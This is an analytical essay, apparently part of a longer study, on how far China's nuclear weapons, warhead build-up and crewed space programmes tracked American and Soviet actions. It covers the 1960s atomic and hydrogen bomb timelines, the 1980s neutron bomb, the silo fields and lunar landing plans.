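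Waiting for a second set of bases would have made sense if China's leaders expected somebody to bomb the first, and American officials had considered doing so. Because President Kennedy worried about a nuclear China, the Pentagon asked for plans for a preventive strike. At a White House meeting in June 1963 William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, suggested that with Soviet cooperation Washington could deal with the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". In November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Maxwell Taylor, found an air plan unsatisfactory. Robert Johnson, the State Department's specialist on the Chinese bomb, wrote the most careful study of a strike in April 1964. He thought that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the political damage and military risk. American planners also did not know where all the plants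 were, so China might test a bomb even after a successful raid. By October the government had decided against a strike, Burr reports.

The American threat could have led Mao to test before a raid could happen or to hide the plants before testing. Whatever its influence, it could only have affected whether China tested in the autumn of 1964 or waited until 1965 or later, because China did not have the uranium for a test much earlier.

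### What American intelligence expected

Of the forecasts in Burr's collection of declassified estimates, the Soviet one came closest to what happened. American officials heard it from Moscow's ambassador.

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected first test |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | US intelligence agencies | Possible by early 1963, but more likely after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| December 1962 | CIA draft | Possible in 1963, but more likely some years later |
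| December 1962 | US Air Force, in dissent | 1963 or 1964 |
| May 1963 | State Department intelligence | Possible by the end of 1963 |
| July 1963 | US intelligence agencies | Possible by early 1964 |
| August 1964 | US intelligence agencies | After the end of 1964 |
| September 1964 | Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin | Almost any time |

American analysts misjudged the date of China's first nuclear test mainly because they expected the bomb to use plutonium. Every earlier nuclear power had used plutonium in its first test, and in 1963 the analysts thought they had found a reactor at Baotou, in northern China, that could make it. They knew about the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou but believed it was too small to supply a bomb. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a nearly finished test site at Lop Nur. The analysts admitted that it was odd for China to prepare a site without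 a bomb to test, but they still expected the test after the end of the year because they could not see where the plutonium would come from. After the explosion, evidence collected by the Air Force showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium, and the State Department's intelligence staff could not explain where it had come from.

China was on time by its own plan, which allowed for a test in 1964 or the first half of 1965. It was late compared with the forecast of July 1963 and early compared with the forecast of August 1964.

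### When the other powers stopped testing

While China worked on its bomb, countries ahead of it twice limited their testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In August 1963 the three signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

In April 1958 Khrushchev asked Zhou to support a halt to nuclear testing. Ivan Arkhipov, the former chief Soviet adviser in China, recalled that Beijing did not reply to a Soviet proposal that year for a ban on tests and production. When Moscow asked in 1959 what China thought about the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese answered that they expected the Soviet Union to deliver the equipment it had promised. In September 1963 Zhou told a Kenyan delegation that the three powers had given up tests in the atmosphere because they already had the data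 they needed. He called the treaty a huge swindle that would leave other countries open to nuclear blackmail.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not change China's schedule for its first atomic test. The nuclear ministry had proposed a 1964 test almost a year before the treaty, and China tested that year. This is good evidence that China followed its own timetable, but it shows little about how China reacts when its rivals slow down, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept building warheads. American officials also promised more underground tests as soon as they had signed. Chinese leaders had some reason to see the treaty as an attempt by the three powers to preserve their lead.

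### Why the layered bomb failed

Work on the hydrogen bomb started long before the atomic bomb was ready. The ministry did not want to distract the atomic bomb designers, so in December 1960 it set up a separate group at the Institute of Atomic Energy. The theoretical physicist Yu Min joined in January 1961, and the group grew to nearly 40 people.

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones, which requires heat and density that only an atomic explosion can provide. Chinese designers began with a Soviet design, the "layer cake", in which layers of fusion fuel and ordinary uranium surround the core of an atomic bomb. The fuel is lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When the core explodes, its neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium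 fuses with the deuterium, and neutrons from the fusion split the ordinary uranium further out.

How this design reached China is unclear. Under the 1957 accord, Moscow was supposed to supply a sample of such a bomb, and Soviet experts helped design a production line for lithium deuteride at Baotou in 1958. Zhang's claim that China built its hydrogen bomb without foreign help is true only of the design that eventually worked.

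The layered bomb fails because the explosion that heats the fuel also blows it apart before the neutrons can make enough tritium. Yu calculated that the fireball lost energy several times faster than fusion supplied it. Adding material made the bomb bigger and heavier without increasing fusion's share of the yield. In the autumn of 1965, a team using computers in Shanghai designed an eight-ton bomb, the heaviest that China's bomber could carry, with a calculated yield of 830 kilotons. To reach a megaton, or 1,000 kilotons, the team needed several kilograms of plutonium, and China would have none to spare until 1968.

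The team got its best clue from a typing mistake. A programmer entered 20 times too much fusion fuel, and the computer returned a yield of three megatons. When the physicists found the error, they saw that it had made the fuel impossibly dense and that density was what they needed. Closely packed nuclei collide more often, so the fuel can burn before it flies apart. Yu concluded that the atomic bomb's energy should compress the fuel before the fuel burned. This needs two separate stages, because in a layered bomb the explosion that should compress the fuel also tears it apart, and the designers could not separate the two effects. The first stage is an atomic bomb, whose radiation travels to the second stage and squeezes the fusion fuel there until it ignites.

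Calculations on 1 and 2 November 1965 supported Yu's idea. In December, Deputy Minister Liu Xiyao made the two-stage bomb the main project and kept the layered one as a backup. The change also removed a bottleneck, because the new design did not need the missing plutonium.

American physicists had found the two-stage principle in 1951 and kept it secret. Chinese designers searched for it in foreign publications. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of The New York Times and Pravda since 1945 from the Beijing library, but found only one sentence about it, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of the physicist Edward Teller. Photographs of foreign missiles helped a little more, because they showed long, cylindrical warheads, whereas a layered bomb is spherical. Some accounts also mention a 1959 meeting between Qian Sanqiang, the head of Chinese atomic research,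 and Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union inside the American bomb program. Zhang allows that Fuchs may have influenced an early Chinese idea, but the designers tested that idea and dropped it. Foreign sources mostly showed them that a solution existed and was not spherical, and they still needed most of 1965 to find it.

### The target of 1968

On 2 November 1964, two weeks after the first atomic test, Zhou asked the nuclear minister, Liu Jie, when the hydrogen bomb would be ready. Liu guessed three to five years, and Zhou answered that five was too many. In January Liu passed on Mao's view that even three years was too slow. On 3 February 1965 the ministry set 1968 as the target for the first hydrogen bomb test, and the special commission approved it the next day. Liu said this would make China the fastest nuclear state to get from a first atomic bomb to a first hydrogen bomb.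 The ministry defined a hydrogen bomb as one with a yield of more than a megaton, with more than 30 percent of it from fusion. It wanted a warhead weighing about one ton that a missile could carry.

Taylor Fravel, an American political scientist who studies Chinese military strategy, gives the target as 1967. Both dates could be right, because Fravel may mean an interim test that Zhang describes. In Zhang's account, the designers had failed to find a workable warhead by July 1965, and the ministry decided to test a layered bomb of about a megaton first, dropping it from an aircraft in 1967, and shrink it for a missile afterwards.

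The hurry was probably not mainly a response to American actions in Vietnam. The target dates from February 1965, a month before the sustained American bombing of North Vietnam began. Zhou told senior officers in May that the United States might use atomic weapons there and later against China, but Zhang attributes the change of plan in July to the failed calculations. Earlier American moves in Vietnam may have contributed to Mao's impatience, though Liu did not mention them when he explained the date.

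China tested a two-stage bomb with a deliberately low yield of 122 kilotons on 28 December 1966. On 17 June 1967 a bomber dropped a full-size one with a yield of 3.3 megatons. Zhang and many Chinese experts count the December test as China's first hydrogen bomb, while Western writers usually count the one in June. Under the ministry's own definition only the June bomb qualifies. China comes first among the five nuclear states either way:

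| State | First atomic test | First successful two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Interval (full months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years 2 months |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China, low yield | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 | 2 years 2 months |
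| China, full yield | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

Two of these intervals depend on which test counts as the first hydrogen bomb. Britain tested a two-stage bomb in May 1957 that fell far short of its planned yield, and counting it would cut the British interval to 4 years and 7 months. The Soviet Union tested its layered bomb in August 1953, 3 years and 11 months after its first atomic test. If Liu had that bomb in mind, China had to test by the end of September 1968 to beat the Soviet interval, so a 1968 target left little margin.

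The record also makes China look faster than it was, because it counts from the atomic bomb rather than from the start of work on the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the American hydrogen bomb program to proceed in January 1950, and the first test came 2 years and 9 months later. China's theory group started in December 1960 and needed six years. China had worked on both bombs at once, and Lanzhou's slow start delayed the uranium for the atomic bomb, which gave the hydrogen bomb theorists more time.

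### France and the Cultural Revolution

France was the only other nuclear state still without a hydrogen bomb, and Chinese leaders were watching its progress. In May 1965 Zhou told the officers that France had fallen behind and would not have uranium-235 from its own plant until 1969.

Two days after the successful test of December 1966, Nie and the program's leaders met at Lop Nur and set the full-size test for 1 October 1967, China's National Day. In January 1967 Peng Huanwu, a deputy director of the weapons academy, speculated that France would test its hydrogen bomb that year instead of in 1968. The designers moved their date up to 1 July, and "being ahead of France" became their slogan. They carried out the test two weeks before the new date.

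Peng was wrong. France tested in August 1968, so China would have been first by almost eleven months even on its original date. Still, this is the clearest case of action and reaction in the history of the two bombs, because people in the program changed a date in response to a rival and their reason is on record. The rivalry could affect the schedule because there was no bottleneck. The full-size bomb was close to the design that had just worked, and its builders reused parts of the abandoned layered bomb, including the casing.

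The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and the state, spread across the country from 16 May 1966, a week after China had tested a small layered bomb. The designers fell behind schedule and did not settle the final plan for the December test until November, but they still tested before the end of the year, as planned. Yu later thought the program was lucky that Liu Xiyao had chosen the two-stage design in December 1965, because if Liu had hesitated for a few more months, the turmoil might have prevented the breakthrough altogether. By 1967 the theorists were quarrelling among themselves. According to Zhang, the race with France helped to calm them, so the rivalry sped up the program partly by giving people under political pressure something else to think about.

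### Which rival set the pace

The Soviet Union had the greatest effect on the program's speed, through the help it supplied. China could do more with Soviet engineers until 1959 and less after they left, while its leaders wanted the bomb at least as much after the withdrawal as before. The program survived because the Soviets left behind designs, some finished plants and thousands of people who had worked with them. If Khrushchev had stopped helping in 1957, China would probably have built the bomb much later, even with equally determined leaders.

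An American effect on the schedule is harder to find. The United States gave Mao a reason to want the bomb and perhaps a reason to test it in October 1964 instead of the following spring. If Washington had stopped building weapons in 1960, Lanzhou would still have produced uranium at the same time. A lasting American retreat from Taiwan might have weakened the case for the bomb during the famine, when officials were looking for things to cut, but no such retreat happened, so nobody can test the idea.

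For the hydrogen bomb, Liu Jie measured China against what other countries had already done. The American interval of seven years was fixed, so this target did not depend on how fast American laboratories worked in 1965. Of the other nuclear powers, only France had yet to test a hydrogen bomb, and Peng's mistaken guess about the date of its test brought the Chinese test forward by three and a half months.

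## Warhead numbers and the neutron bomb

China had a working hydrogen bomb by June 1967, the year the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads. China's leaders then built up their own stockpile very slowly. According to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), China still had only about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them for missiles without the range to hit the American mainland. By the start of 2026 it had about 620.

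### Warheads by decade

The US government has declassified its warhead totals up to 2023. The other figures below are outside estimates, and the Soviet ones could be wrong by thousands. The figures exclude retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

| Year | China | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1970 | 75 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1980 | 200 | 24,100 | 30,000 |
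| 1990 | 230 | 21,400 | 33,000 |
| 2000 | 230 | 10,600 | 12,000 |
| 2010 | 240 | 5,100 | 5,200 |
| 2020 | 290 (in 2019) | 3,750 | 4,300 |
| 2026 | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

Analysts used to estimate that China had about 400 warheads, until the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, put the number at about 200.

The Soviet Union more than tripled its arsenal between 1970 and 1986, to about 40,000 warheads, while China added perhaps 150. Between 1990 and 2010 the United States got rid of three quarters of its warheads and Russia more than four fifths, but the Chinese stockpile stayed at a little over 200. The United States had more than 90 warheads for each Chinese one in 1990 and about 20 in 2010, almost entirely because of American cuts.

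Beijing could see the cuts, because Washington and Moscow wrote many of them into treaties. This is good evidence that China did not base the size of its arsenal on the size of the American one. The build-up is stronger evidence than the reductions, since a country with 230 warheads has little reason to copy cuts that leave its rivals with 5,000 each.

A shortage of bomb material doesn't explain why warhead numbers stayed flat. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, and its stock of 2.9 tonnes is enough for roughly 1,000 warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues). China therefore had most of the plutonium for a much larger arsenal more than thirty years before using it. Missiles were a more serious limit. China's first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, appeared only in 2006, and the original version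 could not reach the continental United States.

### Enough to strike back

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. India is the only other country with such a policy, and it attaches conditions, according to CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*. Foreign governments don't fully trust China's promise. Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule.

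A country that intends to keep such a promise needs enough warheads that some would survive an attack and do damage the enemy would find unacceptable. It does not need enough to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros called this strategy assured retaliation in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010). Mao thought it required few warheads. In 1958 he told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

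The size of a retaliatory force depends on how many of its warheads would reach their targets. Suppose leaders want *k* warheads to do so, a share *s* of the force would survive an attack, and a share *p* of the survivors would get past missile defenses. They need *k* / (*s* × *p*) warheads. With *k* = 20, *s* = 0.2 and no missile defenses, they need 100. If better American sensors and more accurate missiles cut *s* to 0.1, and missile defenses stop a fifth of the survivors, China needs 250, even if the United States has added no warheads. So a Chinese government could ignore American warhead numbers for decades and still react strongly to improvements in American sensors, missile accuracy and missile defenses.

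Which enemy the leaders have in mind also matters. In 1965 they approved a plan for four missiles that would be able to reach Soviet cities, American bases in Asia, and finally the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat and the program's main target. In Zhang's account, the leaders judged the force of the 1980s sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities, and they stopped adding to it. That force could hardly have retaliated against the United States, but by then the United States was almost an ally.

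### A bomb for the technology reserve

On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* revealed that the United States planned to produce a neutron bomb. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb designed to let the neutrons from fusion escape, so that it kills mostly through radiation and does less blast damage. American planners wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in Europe without destroying the towns around them. The Soviet press called it the perfect capitalist bomb because it killed people and spared property.

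Soviet broadcasters demanded to know why China had not joined the protests. In September Zhang Aiping, the general who had toured the nuclear plants in 1961 and now ran strategic weapons programs, declared neutron bombs "not difficult" in a poem published in the *People's Daily*. The weapon designers received orders that year to begin research. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, reconstructs the program from Chinese memoirs, articles and declassified American intelligence.

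Ray finds several possible motives for the order. Deng Xiaoping had told the designers in 1966 that China must do whatever others had already done. Soviet alarm probably made the bomb more attractive. Deng may also have wanted Zhang Aiping's support for spending more on conventional weapons.

Some designers objected to the neutron bomb. Huang Zuqia, a neutron physicist, argued that it had limited uses and would not work against tanks with special armor. Others worried that it would take people and money from the more urgent job of shrinking the warheads for China's long-range missiles. Yu Min, who had worked out the two-stage hydrogen bomb, was in charge of both projects. His team looked for problems the two shared, such as how to make the atomic first stage smaller, and solved those first. This saved money but delayed the neutron bomb.

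In April 1978 President Carter postponed production of the American neutron bomb. China continued its research, and its foreign minister complained to Carter's security adviser that Washington had received nothing from Moscow in return. President Reagan restarted production in 1981. Carter's decision is an imperfect test of what China does when an American program stops, because he halted production but not research, and because the Chinese bomb was meant for the Soviet army. In 1980 Zhang Aiping told a visitor from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that China needed to "bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border".

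Between 1982 and 1984 China carried out five tests related to the neutron bomb and to smaller warheads, then did not test for 30 months. Deng expected a long peace and was moving money to the civilian economy, and Zhang Aiping retired from his main military and Party posts in September 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev had also stopped Soviet tests that July. Ray notes the coincidence but finds no proof that the Soviet halt caused China's pause.

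The prospect of an international test ban helped to end the pause and speed up China's program. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, who was dying of cancer, wrote a report with Yu Min and a colleague. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon have no further need for tests and agree to ban them, so China had to finish its designs before then. The Central Committee approved faster testing and paid for it. China tested a neutron bomb on 29 September 1988, and it carried out 11 more nuclear tests between 1990 and 1996, most likely for smaller missile warheads, before it signed the test ban treaty.

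Ray found no evidence that China ever deployed the neutron bomb, whereas the United States produced and stockpiled its version. Liu Huaqiu, who had worked on the tests, argued in 1988 that the weapon contradicted China's no-first-use policy, required too much plutonium and tritium, and was worse value than precision-guided conventional weapons. But he wanted China to master the technology and keep it as a "technology reserve". Ray uses this phrase as the basis for a general model in which China matches what another power can do to avoid a lasting disadvantage, and puts off the decision to deploy.

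The neutron bomb is only one case, and Ray says his model does not fit the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. Most of the memoirs used as sources appeared soon after a US House committee accused China in 1999 of stealing an American neutron bomb design. They don't mention foreign designs, so they can't show how much the Chinese designers copied.

### The silo fields

In 2021 American researchers found three fields of missile silos in China's northern deserts, under construction since March 2020. The field at Yumen has 120 silos, Hami has 110 and Yulin has 90. China is also adding 30 silos elsewhere for an older missile, the DF-5. Together the new silos equal about three quarters of the American land-based intercontinental missile force.

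The silo fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. The silos are about three kilometers apart, and an attacker who does not know which ones hold missiles has to target all of them. Assigning two warheads to each of the 320 desert silos would use 640 of the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States has deployed.

It is unclear how many silos hold missiles. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American intelligence found in 2024 that some silo lids did not work because of corruption in the missile force. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and Kristensen (2026) estimates only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026.

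### The Pentagon's forecasts

The US Department of Defense sends Congress a yearly report on the Chinese military. Its estimates and forecasts have changed considerably since 2020.

| Report | Chinese warheads at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| 2021 | No figure | 700 by 2027, up to 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
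| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 forecast was too low, if the Pentagon's later estimates are right. The other forecasts may be too high. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 into the future. They can reach a total of more than 600 warheads only by assuming that China has already produced up to 160 warheads for its new silos. Growth has since slowed. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. To get from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add 76 a year.

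The Pentagon has not repeated its forecast of 1,500 Chinese warheads since 2022, Korda notes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026). Its analysts may still stand by the forecast, since the latest report is shorter and mostly covers new information. Some earlier American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020.

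Plutonium could start to limit China's arsenal at around 1,000 warheads. China is building two reactors at Xiapu that, by some estimates, could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 2.9 kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for about 110 warheads a year. The Chinese government says the reactors are civilian. Zhang thinks bomb material is a weaker limit than many analysts assume.

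In November 2026 President Trump said China could catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons within a decade (Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace*). But a Chinese arsenal of 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

### Why China started to build

Beijing has barely acknowledged the expansion and has not explained it. Zhang dates the decision on its scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. If he is right, American moves after 2016 may have affected the details but did not cause the build-up. The American stockpile was still shrinking when Xi made the decision, so China was not responding to growth in it.

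Zhang argues that after 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary and doubted that its small force would survive American precision weapons and get past American missile defenses. The design of the new force is consistent with this, because scattered silos, mobile missiles and early-warning satellites all help a force survive an attack. American weapons explain the timing less well, because Chinese experts had worried about them for decades and Washington had left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. One explanation for the delay is that earlier leaders saw no immediate threat and had other priorities (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). American technology could therefore explain the design of China's new force, but China's changed view of the United States better explains its timing.

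Artificial intelligence has since added to the worry. The *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, many of them about the danger that AI could help the United States find and destroy Chinese missiles, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). These fears are too recent to have started the build-up, but they may prolong it or make Beijing less willing to accept limits.

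The nuclear expert Tong Zhao puts more weight on politics. According to Semafor, he argues that Chinese leaders thought their apparent weakness encouraged American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine Americans' confidence in their country's dominance. This explanation fits the date better, because Xi came to power in 2012 and the decision followed within about four years. Beijing's silence about the silos counts against the idea that it simply wanted prestige, though it showed off several new nuclear missiles at a parade in September 2025.

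Preparation for a war over Taiwan would explain the growth in regional weapons. The number of launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, rose from 18 in 2018 to about 300. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads of less than 10 kilotons, which would suit limited strikes. But only about 100 of the 620 warheads are for regional missiles. The silo missiles could still matter in such a war by discouraging the United States from joining it. All three silo fields may be years from full operation, so they do not seem to be scheduled for 2027, the year of the armed forces' centenary goal.

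There is less evidence for bureaucratic momentum, the idea that the missile force and the weapons industry pushed for a bigger program and then kept it going. The missile force apparently played no part in the decisions on the neutron bomb. In 2004 its commander gained a seat on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and the reforms of 2015 and 2016 made the force a full military service. It therefore had more influence when Xi set the scale of the expansion, but no published document shows it lobbying for the silos. In July 2023 Xi replaced its two top leaders with officers from the navy and the air force. The Pentagon reported slower warhead production for the following year without giving a reason, and construction at the silo fields continued.

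## Crewed spaceflight and the lunar landing planned before 2030

Chinese leaders approved a crewed space program twice, in 1970 and in 1992. The first program ended without a launch. The second put an astronaut in orbit in 2003 and has since led to a space station and a plan to land people on the Moon. In *A Place for One's Mat*, Kulacki and Lewis (2009) reconstruct the decisions up to 2003 from Chinese histories, which they checked where they could with senior people in the program. The histories are probably incomplete because political authorities vetted them, but they openly describe quarrels and shortages of money.

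### The Shuguang capsule

China's first crewed spaceflight program began with a secret meeting of defense science officials in March 1966. Premier Zhou Enlai wanted only a feasibility study, paid for from the budget for China's first satellite. By January 1968 engineers had proposed a two-seat capsule called Shuguang ("dawn"), much like the American Gemini spacecraft of the mid-1960s. After the satellite reached orbit in April 1970, a conference of about 400 experts proposed launching an astronaut by the end of 1973. Mao approved the plan in July, a year after the first American Moon landing. The air force chose 20 astronauts from a pool of 1,840 pilots, and they started a two-year training course in May 1971.

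Four months later the defense minister, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash on his way to the Soviet Union. Lin was Mao's designated successor and had close ties to the air force. The government announced that he had planned to murder Mao, and shortly afterwards Mao disbanded the astronaut corps, saying that affairs on Earth came first.

The program was also short of money. Yang Guoning, an official in the ministry that built the rockets, recalled that Zhou sent him to the planning committee for funds and the committee sent him back to Zhou. In *Successful program ignited by modest spark of an idea*, an account in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhao (2021) blames weak industry and a lack of factories that could make certain components. Project staff kept working with almost no budget until August 1978, when Deng Xiaoping read a grim progress report and cancelled the project. He concluded that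 China should stay out of the space race and build useful satellites.

The American program had little to do with this failure. Mao decided to disband the astronaut corps more than a year before the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. Deng cancelled the project during a lull in American crewed flight, between the last Apollo capsule in 1975 and the first space shuttle in 1981, but by then it had hardly progressed for seven years.

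### Project 921

The 863 Program, which Chinese scientists had proposed partly in response to Reagan's missile defense plans, put crewed spaceflight back on the agenda. In 1987 its space committee chose a space station in low Earth orbit as the goal, because it expected one to be a hallmark of a great power in the next century. The committee could not agree on how to carry crews there. In anonymous scoring in July 1988, a space shuttle beat a capsule by 84 points to 83.69, but two years later the committee recommended the capsule.

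Opponents said that the money would do more good elsewhere in a poor country. They also thought that repeating what the Americans and Soviets had done decades earlier would impress nobody. The dispute held up approval for more than five years, until supporters went around the bureaucracy. In January 1991 Liu Jiyuan, a deputy head of the aerospace ministry, had Deng's son-in-law secretly hand a proposal to another of Deng's relatives. Liu warned that China risked losing the international standing that its first space program had won. Premier Li Peng reportedly said that he could not call crewed spaceflight a wise decision, but that it had to be made.

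The Politburo's Standing Committee approved the crewed spaceflight program on 21 September 1992, and officials named it Project 921 after the date. Kulacki and Lewis attribute the timing to lobbying within the Party and mention no American move from that year. The United States did influence the program's goal, since Chinese scientists took their idea of a great space power largely from the American and Soviet programs.

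Project 921 had three steps. China would first fly a crew, then learn to dock spacecraft and run a small laboratory in orbit, and finally build a permanent station.

| Milestone | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| First uncrewed flight of the Shenzhou capsule | 1998, or 1999 at the latest | November 1999 |
| First crewed flight | By 2002 | October 2003 |
| Docking tests and temporary laboratory | By 2010 | Laboratory Tiangong-1 launched in September 2011; first crewed docking in June 2012 |
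| Permanent station, Tiangong | By 2020 | First module launched in April 2021; third and last in October 2022 |

The first flight met its fallback date, and every other milestone came one or two years late, a short delay for a program planned nearly thirty years ahead.

The fallback date for the first flight mattered because the program still had opponents. By 1997 the capsule was eighteen months behind schedule, and they wanted to use its rocket for a satellite instead. Shen Rongjun, a general who helped run the project, told engineers in Shanghai that missing 1999 would mean breaking a promise to the Central Committee. They shortened the engine tests, and their colleagues adapted a ground-test capsule for flight. Shortly before the launch, engineers opened the capsule to repair two faults and found bad wiring that would have ruined the mission. The repair delayed the launch by a month.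 The Party had made the flight one of its three priorities for 1999, along with the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic and the return of Macao. The pressure to hurry therefore came from the Chinese political calendar and from opponents in Beijing.

American crewed flights have stopped twice since then. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts, and NASA, the American space agency, grounded its shuttles until July 2005. President Jiang Zemin signaled in his message of condolence that China would go ahead with its first crewed flight that autumn. It did, but managers cut the mission from two astronauts for three days to one astronaut for one day. By then a Russian capsule had also landed 400 kilometers off target, a rocket had exploded on its launch pad in Brazil, and the SARS epidemic had brought Beijing to a halt. The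 Columbia accident may have made the Chinese more cautious, but it did not delay the flight.

The second interruption was much longer. NASA retired the shuttle in July 2011, and no American spacecraft carried a crew into orbit until May 2020. China flew crews in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and then none until June 2021. Most of the gap after 2016 was due to problems with the Long March 5, the only Chinese rocket powerful enough to launch the modules of China's space station. It failed in July 2017 and did not fly again until December 2019. Chinese planners had hoped to launch the first module in 2018. The American interruption is a limited test of whether China follows the American pace, because American astronauts kept living on the International Space Station and traveled there in Russian capsules.

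### The American bar on cooperation

China planned its own space station before the Wolf Amendment, which people often say forced it to build one. Chinese planners chose a station in 1987, the leadership approved one in 1992, and the government gave the go-ahead for the present station in September 2010. In April 2011 Congress passed the amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China, and has renewed it every year.

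However, the American refusal to cooperate began before the law, and it did close off an alternative to China building a station alone. In 2007 a Chinese vice minister of science said that China hoped to join the International Space Station, but the United States did not let it in. If China had become a partner, its leaders might have built a smaller station or built it later. Without that option, supporters of the Chinese station did not have to explain why China should build its own instead of renting room on someone else's.

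China's first communications satellite suggests how such a refusal can affect a program. In the late 1970s China tried to buy one from the United States, and the talks failed. Ren Xinmin, the satellite's chief designer and China's lead negotiator, said this was just as well and that China should build its own. He then insisted on a new engine that burned liquid hydrogen, because he feared that decades might pass before anyone tried again to build one. His opponents were right that China could launch a satellite sooner with engines it already had. China launched the satellite in 1984, four years after the date it had registered with the international body that allots orbital positions. In this case the American refusal made the Chinese program more independent and, partly because of Ren's choice, slower.

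China had some foreign help with Project 921. In the mid-1990s it considered buying a complete Soyuz, the Russian crew capsule, but China and Russia did not agree on terms. According to Russian experts, the Chinese got bits and pieces and did most of the work themselves. Shenzhou resembles Soyuz in its layout, and its chief designer had studied in Moscow. The American bar kept China from contact with NASA, the world's most experienced space agency, but Chinese engineers could still learn from Russia's, the second most experienced.

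### Lunar dates side by side

The Moon is a better test than the station was, because the United States has repeatedly started, cancelled and rescheduled programs to return there. President George W. Bush announced the first, which NASA called Constellation. The current program is Artemis.

| Date | American plan for a crewed landing | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Bush: by 2020 | Robotic probes only |
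| October 2007 | Still by 2020 | "No timetable" for a crewed landing |
| February 2010 | President Obama moves to cancel Constellation; no landing date | No date |
| December 2011 | None | Government promises preliminary studies of a crewed landing |
| April 2016 | None | A senior official, Zhang Yulin: in 15 to 20 years, so between 2031 and 2036 |
| December 2017 | President Trump orders a return to the Moon; NASA then plans for 2028 | No official date |
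| March 2019 | Vice President Pence: by 2024 | No official date |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest | No official date; the senior engineer Ye Peijian thinks a landing before 2030 possible |
| May 2023 | Still 2025 | Before 2030 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 | Before 2030 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 | Before 2030 |
| November 2026 | 2028 | Before 2030 |

Bush's announcement did not lead China to set a date for a lunar landing. In 2007 Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, said he expected Chinese astronauts to reach the Moon before Americans returned, and Chinese officials replied they had no such plans. He repeated the prediction in January 2008, according to The Space Review, an American magazine that doubted Beijing saw itself in a competition.

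When Obama cancelled Constellation in 2010, China had no landing date to postpone, so the cancellation is weak evidence of how it would react to an American halt. But Chinese interest in a landing continued. The government announced its first studies of a crewed landing at the end of 2011, when the United States was not planning one.

The period from 2016 to 2023 is harder to interpret. Zhang Yulin, a general and deputy commander of the crewed program, had spoken of a landing in the 2030s. By May 2023 the official date was before 2030. In between, Trump had directed NASA to return to the Moon and Pence had demanded a landing within five years. China may have moved its date forward in response, and this is the only case in the table where that seems likely.

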